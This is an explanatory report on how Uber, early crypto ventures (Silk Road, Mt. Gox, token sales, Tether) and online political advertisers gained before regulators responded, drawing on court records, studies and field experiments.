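Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, examined how American cities, state legislatures and courts dealt with Uber and found a two-step pattern. First, Uber successfully disregarded the existing rules, which stayed in force. Then, when governments did regulate the company, they gave it separate rules and kept taxis under the old ones, whereas deregulation would have freed both. California followed this pattern closely. The commission let ride-hailing companies set their own fares and number of vehicles but lifted no restrictions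 on San Francisco's taxis.

They call the result "challenger capture". In the usual account of regulatory capture, an established industry gains influence over its regulators and uses it to keep newcomers out. Here the newcomer largely got the terms it wanted, partly by mobilising its customers and drivers. Drivers gained less than the company from this alliance. Their claims to employment rights went to court, mostly through lawyers acting for them, and had not succeeded by 2018.

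"Capture" describes some of the later battles better than the first one. In 2012 the companies' lobbying was still fairly undeveloped, and Flores Dewey and Rayle attribute much of the outcome to officials who had their own reasons for wanting ride-hailing to succeed. Lee and Peevey may have needed little persuading. The companies did hire well-connected lobbyists and collect over 6,000 signatures, but similar efforts would probably have achieved less against a hostile mayor and a strong taxi lobby.

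### Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands

Germany also had strict taxi rules and an organised taxi industry, yet it shut down Uber's cheapest service within a year. Uber began in Berlin in January 2013 with limousines, which caused no trouble. In April 2014 it introduced UberPop, its European service using unlicensed drivers in their own cars. Taxi companies sued at once. When Uber expanded to Hamburg in July, it faced an injunction within days, and in September Taxi Deutschland, a taxi-booking service, won a nationwide injunction. A Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

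California ordered Sidecar and Lyft to stop within about two months of Sidecar's launch, while the nationwide German injunction took five months. But German taxi companies could go to court themselves without waiting for a regulator, and they ran sting operations to catch drivers who ignored the ban. In California, enforcement depended on officials whose political superiors wanted the service to continue.

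Thelen attributes the difference to the coalitions that formed in each country. German taxi companies had three national associations, so they could respond together and turn local disputes into a single legal question. In the United States, cities and states made their own decisions, and politicians competed to appear friendly to innovation. The early German injunctions also kept UberPop from recruiting enough drivers. Customers faced long waits even in Munich, and Uber never built the large group of satisfied users that defended it in the United States.

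Her evidence includes 631 newspaper articles on disputes over Uber. The taxi industry appeared in 58 percent of the German articles but only 23 percent of the American ones. Tax authorities appeared in 28 percent of the Swedish articles but were not among the five most frequently mentioned groups in Germany or the United States. These counts measure what journalists covered, which may differ from what decided the outcome, so the argument relies more on the histories of each country.

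Sweden had deregulated its taxis before Uber arrived, and a marketing manager at Stockholm's oldest taxi company welcomed Uber as a push to modernise. The main objection was that drivers might not declare their income. This united taxi companies, unions and tax officials, who appealed to the public as taxpayers who relied on everyone else paying their share. Sweden eventually barred UberPop but changed its taxi rules so that UberX, which used licensed drivers in Sweden, could continue. Its response was slower and more accommodating than Germany's.

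The outcome was similar in the Netherlands. A Dutch court ruled in December 2014 that UberPop drivers were breaking the taxi law. Uber kept the service running until November 2015, then withdrew it but continued to offer rides with licensed drivers. Unlike California, the Netherlands never created a separate category for unlicensed drivers, so Uber could not turn its early use of the technology into a lasting right to use it.

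In all three European countries, Uber lost its service with ordinary, unlicensed drivers, the part of its business that most resembled the jitneys. When Thelen wrote, the United States was the only rich democracy where that service was still thriving. The apps and the company were much the same everywhere, so the technology alone cannot explain how much Uber gained.

### The drivers' employment status

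Safety rules reached ride-hailing long before rules on employment. Uber treats its drivers as independent contractors, which in many countries leaves them without sick pay, a minimum wage or protection against dismissal. The European Commission proposed a Platform Work Directive in late 2021. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, governments disagreed over the criteria for who counts as an employee, reached a deal only at the third attempt, in March 2024, and left most of the detail to each country. They had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

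By late November, only three of the 27 member states (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia) had met the date, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would be late. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the directive, and its count is unofficial. A month earlier, no country had fully complied, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). The three may have finished in November, or the two counts may use different standards of compliance. On the day of the deadline, the responsible EU commissioner was still urging governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reported.

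Drivers can be protected even where a government has missed the deadline. Mondaq notes that Spain and Belgium had already introduced a presumption of employment for platform workers, in 2021 and 2023 respectively. Late governments face legal action by the Commission and eventually fines. In 2025 the EU's top court fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a different directive, on whistle-blowers. Even so, Human Rights Watch suggests that some governments may be waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform rules, as it did with its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026.

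Under the directive, a worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, regardless of the contract's wording. The platform then has to prove otherwise. This helps individual drivers, who would struggle to gather evidence about how an app assigns rides and sets pay. Countries can make the presumption even easier to use. For example, Poland's draft law, published in August 2026, would let labour inspectors start a case themselves.

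Even a government that acted promptly could not apply the presumption to past work. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, it applies only from that date, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Uber opened in Paris in December 2011, so a driver who had worked there since then would have to rely on older law for any claim about the first 15 years.

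## What did small groups gain in early crypto markets?

In January 2009, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto released Bitcoin, a digital currency that let strangers pay each other over the internet without a card company. A network of computers checks each payment and adds it to a public record called the blockchain, and no company or government runs the currency. Banks and card companies can turn away a customer who seems too risky, but they could not stop a small group from accepting bitcoins, whatever it sold and wherever its customers lived.

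Small groups soon built other businesses around cryptocurrency. An exchange swaps bitcoins for ordinary money and usually holds both for its customers, much as a bank would. In a token sale, a group creates its own digital coin and sells it to the public to fund a project. A stablecoin is a digital coin meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. To support that value, its issuer typically holds a dollar's worth of assets for each coin.

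These uses of crypto spread at different times and met different responses, so each had its own gap between spread and response. Police closed the best-known market for illegal drugs less than three years after it opened, while the largest stablecoin had existed for almost eleven years when Congress first passed a law on stablecoins.

### Silk Road

Ross Ulbricht, an American in his mid-twenties, opened the drug market Silk Road around January 2011. Buyers reached the website through Tor, software that hides a user's location, and paid in bitcoin. The site held each payment in escrow and took a commission.

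Ulbricht ran Silk Road with a small support staff, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Three Individuals* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2013). Administrators answered complaints and settled disputes, and moderators oversaw the discussion forums. He paid each of them about $50,000 to $75,000 a year. The three men charged were aged 24, 25 and 40 and lived in Virginia, Ireland and Australia.

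Before Ulbricht's sentencing, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, counted over 1.5 million Silk Road transactions worth nearly $214 million, with over 100,000 buyer accounts and nearly 4,000 seller accounts (*Government Sentencing Submission*, 2015). The average was about $140 per transaction and $54,000 per seller account, although a few large dealers probably sold far more than the rest. Prosecutors attributed nearly 95 percent of the sales to drugs. That may be a share of the number of sales rather than their value, because Patterson Belknap's *A Long Journey Through Silk Road Appeal* (2017) gives about $183 million for drugs, or 86 percent of the total value.

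The FBI's first estimates were much higher. In 2013 it put sales at $1.2 billion and Ulbricht's commissions at nearly $80 million, NHPR reported. Later figures for the commissions are $18 million, which KQED attributes to prosecutors, and over $13 million, in UNODC's *United States of America v. Ross William Ulbricht*, a United Nations case summary. Much of the gap arose because the FBI converted past sales at the 2013 bitcoin price, although a bitcoin had been worth far less when many of them took place.

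An independent study supports the lower figures. For *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), the computer scientist Nicolas Christin collected the site's public listings for about six months and used buyers' mandatory feedback as a proxy for sales. He estimated monthly sales of about $1.2 million and commissions of about $92,000, or nearly 8 percent. At that rate, $214 million in sales would have produced about $16 million in commissions. At the monthly pace he estimated, sales over the site's life would have totaled only about $40 million, so most of its growth probably came after he stopped measuring in July 2012.

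Sellers gained too. Michael Duch, who had never dealt drugs before, testified that he built a busy heroin trade from his living room in a few weeks. He bought from his usual street supplier near New York and charged double on Silk Road, partly because he was mailing heroin to places where it was harder to find. The site gave him customers, advice and a way to collect payment, all of which a new street dealer would have had to find for himself.

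Prosecutors linked six deaths to drugs from the site, including those of two 16-year-old boys who took a synthetic drug sold as a substitute for LSD. The defence disputed the cause of at least one of the deaths.

Selling heroin was already illegal, so the authorities could act without a new rule once they had a suspect. American officials learned of Silk Road in 2011, after they intercepted a package of drugs at a Chicago airport, but agents were still investigating several possible owners in 2012. They arrested Ulbricht on 1 October 2013 and closed the site a day later, about 33 months after it opened.

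Ulbricht kept little of what he had made. The government seized about 173,991 bitcoins, worth over $150 million when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the total. It sold the 144,336 from his laptop for $48.2 million, or about $334 each (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Forfeiture Of $48 Million*). A judge sentenced him to life in prison on 29 May 2015 (DEA, *Ross Ulbricht, A/k/a “Dread Pirate Roberts,” Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court*, 2015), and he was imprisoned until a presidential pardon in January 2025.

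The arrest closed Silk Road, but the wider trade continued. Prosecutors told the court that other markets had followed Ulbricht's blueprint and sold a broader range of goods. Christin and Kyle Soska, who tracked these markets from 2013 to 2015, found that sales recovered after police operations. People could still buy drugs this way long after October 2013, so by that measure the window remained open.

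### Mt. Gox

Mark Karpelès, the head of the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox, was one of the men whom agents wrongly suspected of running Silk Road. Mt. Gox had opened to bitcoin traders in July 2010 and was the largest bitcoin exchange in the world by early 2013. By then, 45 percent of bitcoin exchanges had already closed, according to research cited in *Price Manipulation in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Gandal, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018).

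Gandal and colleagues studied trading records leaked from Mt. Gox in early 2014. The records cover about 18 million trades between April 2011 and November 2013 and include an identification number for each user. Most of these trades do not appear on the public blockchain because they took place only in the exchange's own books. The identification numbers allowed the researchers to follow two automated traders that bloggers had already noticed and named Markus and Willy.

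| | Markus | Willy |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2013 | 14 February to 27 September | 27 September to at least 30 November, when the data end |
| Accounts | 1 | 49, used one after another |
| Days with purchases | 33 of 225 | 50 of 65 |
| Bitcoins acquired | 335,898 | 268,132 |
| Nominal cost | About $76 million | About $112 million |
| Share of Mt. Gox trading on those days | About 21% | About 18% |

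Neither trader seems to have paid for its bitcoins. Markus's account received credit for coins that almost certainly did not exist. Willy bought from real customers, and the exchange credited their accounts with dollars it had probably never received. Karpelès later confirmed at his trial in Japan that Mt. Gox itself had operated the Willy accounts.

The price of bitcoin rose on 79 percent of the days when either trader was buying and on 55 percent of the other days. In the last three months of the data, it rose by an average of $21.85 on the 50 days when Willy was active and fell by an average of $0.88 on the other 41. That adds up to a rise of about $1,090 on Willy's days and a fall of about $36 on the others, so Willy's days account for more than the entire climb from around $150 to over $1,000.

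Gandal and colleagues then checked whether hacking attacks could explain the pattern, using a regression of this form:

daily return = a + b₁ × Markus + b₂ × Willy + b₃ × attacks + error

The variables Markus and Willy each equal one on days when that trader was buying and zero on other days. The attack term stands for three similar variables, which mark days when attacks overloaded Mt. Gox with traffic, the days after those attacks, and days with other kinds of attack. With these controls, daily returns on each of the four main dollar exchanges were 4.1 to 4.7 percentage points higher on days when Willy was buying. They were 2.7 to 4.3 points higher on days when Markus was buying, though the evidence was weaker on one exchange. Prices probably moved together because traders could buy on one exchange and sell on another.

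This is strong evidence of a link, but the bots did not trade on randomly chosen days. If Mt. Gox ran them mostly when customers were already eager to buy, some of the rise would have happened anyway. Demand from China was also growing fast that autumn, and the regression does not control for it. Gandal and colleagues therefore say only that the trading likely caused the rise.

Mt. Gox had two possible motives for using the trading bot Willy to buy customers' bitcoins with invented dollars. Heavy trading attracted other customers, who paid fees. The exchange may also have been hiding a theft of about 650,000 bitcoins, which one theory dates to June 2011. Customers who asked for bitcoins had to receive them immediately, but those who asked for dollars could be told that the bank was limiting withdrawals. The purchases therefore replaced debts due immediately with debts that Mt. Gox could delay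 paying.

Mt. Gox collapsed in February 2014. Customers who had left their money there waited almost ten years for the first repayments. People who had bought near the peak on any exchange waited more than three years for the price to return to that level. Those who sold to the Willy trading bot and withdrew their dollars in time gained from the high price, probably without knowing what had caused it.

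American rules already applied to Mt. Gox while Markus was still trading. On 18 March 2013, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, published guidance that classed virtual-currency exchanges as money transmitters, which had to register and report suspicious payments. People who only spent bitcoins were exempt. In May, officials seized about $5 million from accounts linked to Mt. Gox because its American subsidiary had not registered. The exchange registered at the end of June.

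Once enforcement began, FinCEN's response quickly changed one kind of conduct. It did not prevent the fraud, since the Willy trading bot started buying three months after Mt. Gox registered with FinCEN. The rules were meant to catch money launderers and did not test whether an exchange held the coins it owed.

New York's financial regulator filled that gap with the BitLicense, finalised in June 2015. A licensed exchange had to hold every coin it owed to customers, keep enough capital and submit to examinations. Several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers that August to avoid the cost, much as the Ogden jitney firm had done when faced with a bond. Counting from the opening of Mt. Gox, the window lasted 32 months if it ended with FinCEN's guidance, or 61 months if it ended when New York's solvency rules began to affect exchanges.

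### Token sales

A token sale needs only a plan that people will pay for, while an exchange needs customers and a bank account. The first well-known token sale was in July 2013. Token sales became much easier after Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, launched in July 2015. A single programmer could then create a token by adapting a short piece of code, so July 2015 is a reasonable availability date.

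In the spring of 2016, a German start-up called Slock.it promoted the DAO, an investment fund designed to run through a program on Ethereum. Buyers paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund and share in any profits. The sale raised about $150 million in a month. In June an attacker used a flaw in the code to divert about a third of the money. Most Ethereum users then agreed to reverse the theft by altering the blockchain's record, which was not an option for customers of Mt. Gox.

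The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, published its report on the DAO on 25 July 2017. In announcing it, the SEC (2017) warned that token sales could fall under securities law whatever terminology or technology the seller used. The SEC applied a test from *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, a Supreme Court case of 1946 about plots in a Florida orange grove. Under this test, a deal is an investment contract, and therefore a security, if people

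- invest money
- in a common enterprise
- with a reasonable expectation of profit
- that depends on the managerial efforts of others.

The DAO's buyers paid in ether, which counted as investing money because ether has value, and they pooled it in a fund meant to earn a return. Its promoters argued that the buyers ran the fund themselves by voting. The SEC disagreed, because Slock.it and the "curators" it had chosen decided which proposals could go to a vote, and thousands of anonymous holders could hardly organise to control them. The promoters should therefore have registered the sale or qualified for an exemption. The SEC took no action against them, so the report served as a warning.

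Industry trackers estimate that token sales raised about $6 billion to $7 billion in 2017. Their totals for 2018 range from under $8 billion to over $20 billion, partly because they treat the largest sales differently. One company, Block.one, raised about $4 billion in a sale that ran across both years, and the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion from private investors. So a few well-connected firms took a large share of the money, but hundreds of small teams also raised sums that a bank or venture investor would probably have refused them.

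Early buyers did well on average. In *Digital Tulips?* (2021), Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky studied token sales that raised $12 billion and found an average return of 179 percent between the sale and the first day of open trading, about 16 days later. When they counted tokens that failed to reach an exchange promptly as a total loss and adjusted for rises in the wider market, the average fell to 82 percent. Most of these sales took place during a boom, and an average can be high even if many buyers lose everything.

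The projects often disappeared. Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that fewer than half were still active on Twitter about four months after their sale. In *Initial Coin Offerings* (2020), Howell, Niessner and Yermack studied more than 1,500 sales and found that issuers that disclosed more and committed credibly to the project were more likely to survive and hire staff.

The number of fraudulent offerings depends on the definition of fraud. The advisory firm Satis Group classed almost 80 percent of the 2017 offerings as scams, but these took only about 11 percent of the money. Its count included projects that other investors had labelled scams. The *Wall Street Journal* found plain warning signs, such as copied business plans and invented executives, in 271 of 1,450 offerings. Even some large, successful sales gave buyers weak protection. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney et al., 2019) compared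 the promises and the code of the 50 top-grossing sales of 2017. Many issuers had not promised to stop insiders from enriching themselves, and some had kept an undisclosed power to change the code.

China banned token sales in September 2017. That December, the US SEC issued its first order over an unregistered token sale with no claim of fraud. The order was against Munchee, a restaurant-review app, which stopped selling tokens on the second day and returned the money. The SEC imposed its first fines for such sales in November 2018, 40 months after Ethereum's launch and 16 months after the DAO report. The two start-ups it fined also had to offer refunds.

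Token sales had already collapsed by then, which makes the effect of enforcement hard to isolate. Ether lost more than 80 percent of its value during 2018, so buyers had less to spend and less reason to hope for a profit. Facebook also banned advertisements for token sales that January, and Google did the same in June. Enforcement probably did more to prevent a recovery than to cause the collapse. It also took little from the largest seller, Block.one, which settled with the SEC in 2019 for $24 million, less than 1 percent of what it had raised.

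### Tether

Of the small groups described here, Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, earned the most. It issued its first dollar tokens in October 2014. When customers buy tokens, Tether invests their dollars, mostly in US Treasury bills, and keeps the interest. Fortune reports that these reserves grew from about $5 billion to about $187 billion in five years and that the company has fewer than 200 employees.

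Tether made over $10 billion in net profit in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Tether Reports $10B+ Profits in Past Year* (2026), which draws on the company's published accounts. Estrada's *Tether minted around $15 billion in profit last year* (2026) gives a higher figure. Even the lower figure is more than $50 million per employee. An accounting firm checks Tether's figures each quarter, but these checks are narrower than a full audit.

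Interest alone would not have produced Tether's 2025 profit. Tether reported $141 billion of exposure to Treasury debt at the end of 2025, which would earn $5.6 billion a year at an assumed rate of 4 percent. The rest must have come largely from gains on other assets, which are less dependable than interest. Tether (2026) reported a net profit of about $1.04 billion for the first quarter of 2026, well below the 2025 quarterly average.

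The company has few employees but a lot of money, like Uber after its first few years. Its income also comes from other people's savings. At the same rate, someone holding $1,000 in tokens gives up $40 of interest a year, which may be worth it if their bank is unreliable or their currency is losing value.

Holders of Tether's tokens also took a risk they could not see. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, found that Tether held enough dollars to back its tokens on only 27.6 percent of days in a 26-month period from 2016 to 2018. Tether paid $41 million to settle that case in 2021. Earlier that year, it and a sister company paid New York $18.5 million and agreed to stop doing business with people in the state. The two settlements total $59.5 million, a little over two days of Tether's profit at the 2025 rate.

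Tether's customers avoided the losses this shortfall could have caused. But TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on trading in a companion token, collapsed along with that token in May 2022. The collapse erased roughly $40 billion of market value, much of it belonging to small investors.

### Rules on paper and rules enforced

The GENIUS Act, the first federal statute on stablecoins, became law on 18 July 2025, 129 months after Tether issued its first tokens. Issuers must back each coin with cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets, and publish the make-up of their reserves every month. The Act also forbids them to pay interest to holders, which protects the source of Tether's profits. It gave regulators time to write detailed rules and takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

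The European Union changed the stablecoin market sooner. Its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires issuers and exchanges to obtain authorisation. The Commission proposed it in September 2020, and the EU adopted it in May 2023. The stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from that December, although existing firms could have until July 2026 to obtain a licence. Tether did not seek authorisation. Large exchanges, including Coinbase and Binance, did much of the enforcement by ending sales of Tether's token to European customers between December 2024 and March 2025.

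The table lists the date of each general response and the first clear sign that it altered what firms did.

| Response | On paper | First clear change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN guidance | March 2013 | Mt. Gox registers in June 2013, after the seizure of accounts |
| New York's BitLicense | June 2015 | Exchanges leave the state in August 2015 |
| SEC report on the DAO | July 2017 | Munchee returns buyers' money in December 2017 |
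| MiCA | May 2023 | Exchanges begin to drop Tether's token in December 2024 |
| GENIUS Act | July 2025 | Main duties take effect by January 2027 |

The delay was shortest when officials could seize money or refuse a licence at once, and longest when a new law gave firms time to prepare.

The United States still has no statute that decides who regulates most other crypto trading. The CLARITY Act would divide the job between the SEC and the CFTC, giving the CFTC the larger share. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *CLARITY Act* (2026). In the Senate, the parties could not agree whether to bar senior officials from profiting from crypto businesses.

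On 15 September 2026, the bill failed to get the 60 votes it needed to proceed. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports 49 votes in favour and 50 against. National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act* (2026) reports the reverse, but EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) supports WYSO's count. The bill was still pending on 22 October, and Congress had not settled the question more than 16 years after Mt. Gox opened.

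Meanwhile, in March 2026, the SEC and the CFTC jointly classified 18 crypto assets, including bitcoin and ether, as commodities. The SEC has also proposed rules for selling crypto assets that count as securities. A later administration could reverse these measures more easily than a statute. Enforcement has already shifted without Congress changing the securities laws. WYSO notes that the SEC pursued crypto firms aggressively under President Biden and changed course under President Trump.

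## What did unregulated political advertising on social media achieve?

Investigators could count most of what Silk Road earned, but the gains from political advertising are harder to measure because advertisers usually want votes, and ballots are secret. In 2016, two groups that advertised on Facebook got the results they wanted. The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, favoured Donald Trump for president, and Vote Leave campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Later studies make it unlikely that online ads swung these votes, although nobody ran an experiment on either campaign at the time. Before those studies, many people had concluded that the ads swung both.

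### Ads that only their audience could see

Anyone watching an American television channel, including rival campaigns and the press, can see the political ads on it. The ads must identify who paid for them, and stations must keep a public record of who bought them. Britain bans paid political ads on television and radio, and requires printed campaign material to include its publisher's name.

Facebook began selling ads through a self-service website in November 2007. A buyer could choose an audience by age, location or interests, and from 2012 could also upload a list of people for Facebook to match with its users. Facebook could then find other users who resembled them. Each ad appeared only to its chosen audience, and Facebook kept no public record of it, so a campaign could make a claim to one group of voters without giving its opponents a chance to reply.

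Small groups could afford these ads. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) puts the average cost of presidential ads in 2020 at about $25 per thousand appearances in users' feeds. Digital ads grew from 2 or 3 percent of American political ad spending in 2016 to 18 percent in 2020.

American disclosure rules did cover some online ads. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) left the whole internet out of its definition of public political advertising until a court rejected that definition in 2004. The FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) expanded the definition to include ads that someone pays to place on another person's website, but no other online communication. A candidate's paid ad on Facebook therefore needed a disclaimer (a statement of who paid for it), while unpaid posts were generally exempt.

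The FEC's disclaimer rules exempted small items, such as campaign buttons, and places where a disclaimer would be impracticable. Google sold text ads of up to 95 characters, and in 2010 it asked the FEC whether campaigns could put the disclaimer on the page the ad linked to. The commissioners decided that such ads were lawful but, according to the FEC, could not agree on why.

Facebook made a similar request in April 2011. Its standard ads allowed 25 characters in the title and 135 in the body, according to the FEC's draft opinion *AO 2011-09* (2011). The FEC never issued a final opinion, according to the law-firm newsletter *FEC Concludes Certain Facebook Ads Require Disclaimers* (2018). A rule had existed since 2006, but for years advertisers could plausibly claim that it did not apply to them.

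### The Internet Research Agency

The IRA's staff posed as Americans and posted about divisive subjects such as race and immigration. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that they wanted to polarise Americans and that their work was part of the Russian government's covert support for its favoured candidate.

The IRA bought over 3,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram for about $100,000 from June 2015 to August 2017, International Business Times reported from Facebook's testimony to Congress. In written answers to senators, Facebook estimated how many people saw the ads and how many received the IRA's unpaid posts directly. The Washington Times (2017) gives a larger estimate, which includes people who may have seen the posts because others liked or shared them.

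| | Paid ads | Unpaid posts |
|---|---|---|
| Output | More than 3,000 on Facebook and Instagram | About 80,000 on Facebook and 120,000 on Instagram |
| Payment to Facebook | About $100,000 | None |
| People reached directly on Facebook | 11.4 million | About 29 million |
| People possibly reached, including through likes and shares | No separate estimate | 126 million |

The best-known figure, 126 million people, mostly measures the reach of the IRA's unpaid posts. It includes everyone who might have seen even one post in more than two years. The posts made up about 0.004 percent of Facebook content, or one item in 25,000.

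Much of the advertising came too late to affect the election. Only 44 percent of the ad views came before the vote, and Courthouse News, citing an analysis by the research firm Graphika, places the peak in April 2017. The targeting was also fairly crude. Gizmodo reported that only about a quarter of the ads were aimed at particular places. On Google, two accounts linked to the IRA spent just $4,700, according to eWeek.

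The IRA spent little on advertising, but it was a larger organisation than that suggests. American prosecutors, who charged it in February 2018, said that more than 80 employees were working on the American operation by July 2016. They put the monthly budget of the wider project, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, at over $1.25 million in September 2016. All the IRA's Facebook ads together cost less than a tenth of that. Most of the money presumably went on staff and other costs of running fake accounts, so another group could not have copied the whole operation for $100,000.

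A clearer disclaimer rule would probably have exposed few of the ads. Facebook said in 2017 that most of them did not mention the election, voting or a candidate. The law already barred foreigners from spending money on American elections, but Facebook did not check whether the buyers were American, and it accepted roubles for some of the ads.

### Vote Leave and Cambridge Analytica

Vote Leave was the official campaign for leaving the EU and could legally spend up to £7 million. It reported paying about £2.7 million to AggregateIQ, a small Canadian company that placed its online ads. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign, later claimed that it had shown nearly a billion targeted ads, most of them close to polling day.

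Some of the ads warned about Turkey joining the EU. Others offered £50 million to anyone who could predict the result of every match in a football tournament, which helped the campaign collect voters' contact details. Most people had no way to look through the ads until July 2018, two years after the referendum, when a parliamentary committee published copies that Facebook had supplied.

The Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance in Britain, reported that same month that Vote Leave had broken its spending limit by almost £500,000. A youth group called BeLeave had paid AggregateIQ more than £675,000 with money from Vote Leave, and the commission found that the two campaigns had worked to a common plan. It fined Vote Leave £61,000. Existing law already prohibited the overspending, whether the money went on online advertising or leaflets.

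Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, attracted even more attention. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a personality quiz that roughly 300,000 Facebook users installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on up to 87 million people, by Facebook's estimate. He passed much of it to Cambridge Analytica, which used it to build profiles of American voters.

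Investigators established that the data collection was improper. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the most the law then allowed. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion over a wider set of privacy failures, and the commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the people who took the quiz.

The investigations did not show that Cambridge Analytica's personality profiles changed anyone's vote. Trump's campaign paid the company about $6 million in 2016, but the company said it had not used the profiles in that work. After a three-year inquiry, the Information Commissioner reported in October 2020 that the company's methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology, and that some of its staff had worried about exaggerated claims to clients. She also found that it had played no part in the Brexit referendum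 beyond some early enquiries involving the UK Independence Party's data.

### Did the ads change votes?

Reach is a poor measure of persuasion, because the people who see a political message may already agree with it. The IRA also posted 10.4 million tweets, according to the research firm New Knowledge, and researchers have studied its audience most closely on Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from 1,496 American users to the accounts they followed. The polling firm YouGov surveyed these users in April 2016, again shortly before the election, and once more after it. The researchers collected the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed over eight months and identified those from the IRA.

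One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many exposures as Democrats or independents, so the IRA mainly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

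To look for an effect, Eady and colleagues compared each person's earlier and later answers, using a regression of this form:

change in attitude or vote = a + b × log(IRA posts in the feed + 1) + error

The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and opinions, polarisation or votes. Its model predicts that exposure changed Trump's vote among these users by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the top of that range is not trivial. But the range applies only to Twitter users, about a fifth of American adults, so the effect on the whole electorate would have been smaller.

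The study was not an experiment, and people who saw more IRA posts may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. It also did not cover Facebook or the Russian hacking of Democratic emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the IRA may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which could have weakened their trust in elections.

Better evidence on ads comes from experiments in 2020. The left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. Before starting, it randomly selected some voters to receive no ads. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) compared about 1.7 million voters whom Acronym targeted with 288,000 whom it left out. Facebook matched about 60 percent of the targeted voters to its users, and these voters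 were shown ads 754 times on average.

The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people whom a statistical model classed as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those classed as leaning towards Trump. The difference between these two changes was statistically significant, but only modestly.

Acronym spent about $2.70 for each voter it targeted. Targeting 1,000 Biden leaners and 1,000 Trump leaners would therefore have cost $5,400. If they voted as the model predicted, Biden would have gained four votes and Trump would have lost three, so each vote of advantage cost roughly $770. This estimate leaves out anyone the ads persuaded to switch sides, which the experiment could not measure because voting records show only whether people voted, not whom they chose. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it implausible that Russia's Facebook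 ads changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election.

Acronym's control group still saw ads from other campaigns. In an experiment that Allcott and colleagues ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, Meta replaced every political ad with other ads for a random set of participants during the last six weeks before the 2020 election. Another group on Facebook lost only the ads that relied on advertisers' own data, such as uploaded lists of voters. The sample, including the control groups, was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Academic researchers had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

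The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political ads a week. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge, polarisation or donations. Removing only the list-targeted ads seemed to raise Trump's vote slightly, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and removing all political ads had no such effect.

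Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters. Ads asking for donations received 46 percent of the views, and ads meant to persuade received 26 percent. The advertising could still have been worth buying. Allcott and colleagues ruled out a gain of more than 30 net votes per $1,000, but that limit is well above the six or so that an earlier study estimated for television ads. They also could not rule out that donations more than covered the cost.

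Other trials had similar results. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan, 2024) describes three British experiments in which online ads failed to increase registration among under-registered groups. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports a separate experiment, run with Meta, on people who left the platforms altogether before the vote. They took part in politics less, mainly because they did less online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the preset threshold for significance.

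At the upper limit of 30 net votes per $1,000, the IRA's $100,000 would have bought at most 3,000 votes across the country in 2016, while Trump's combined margin in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin was about 78,000. This calculation excludes the unpaid posts.

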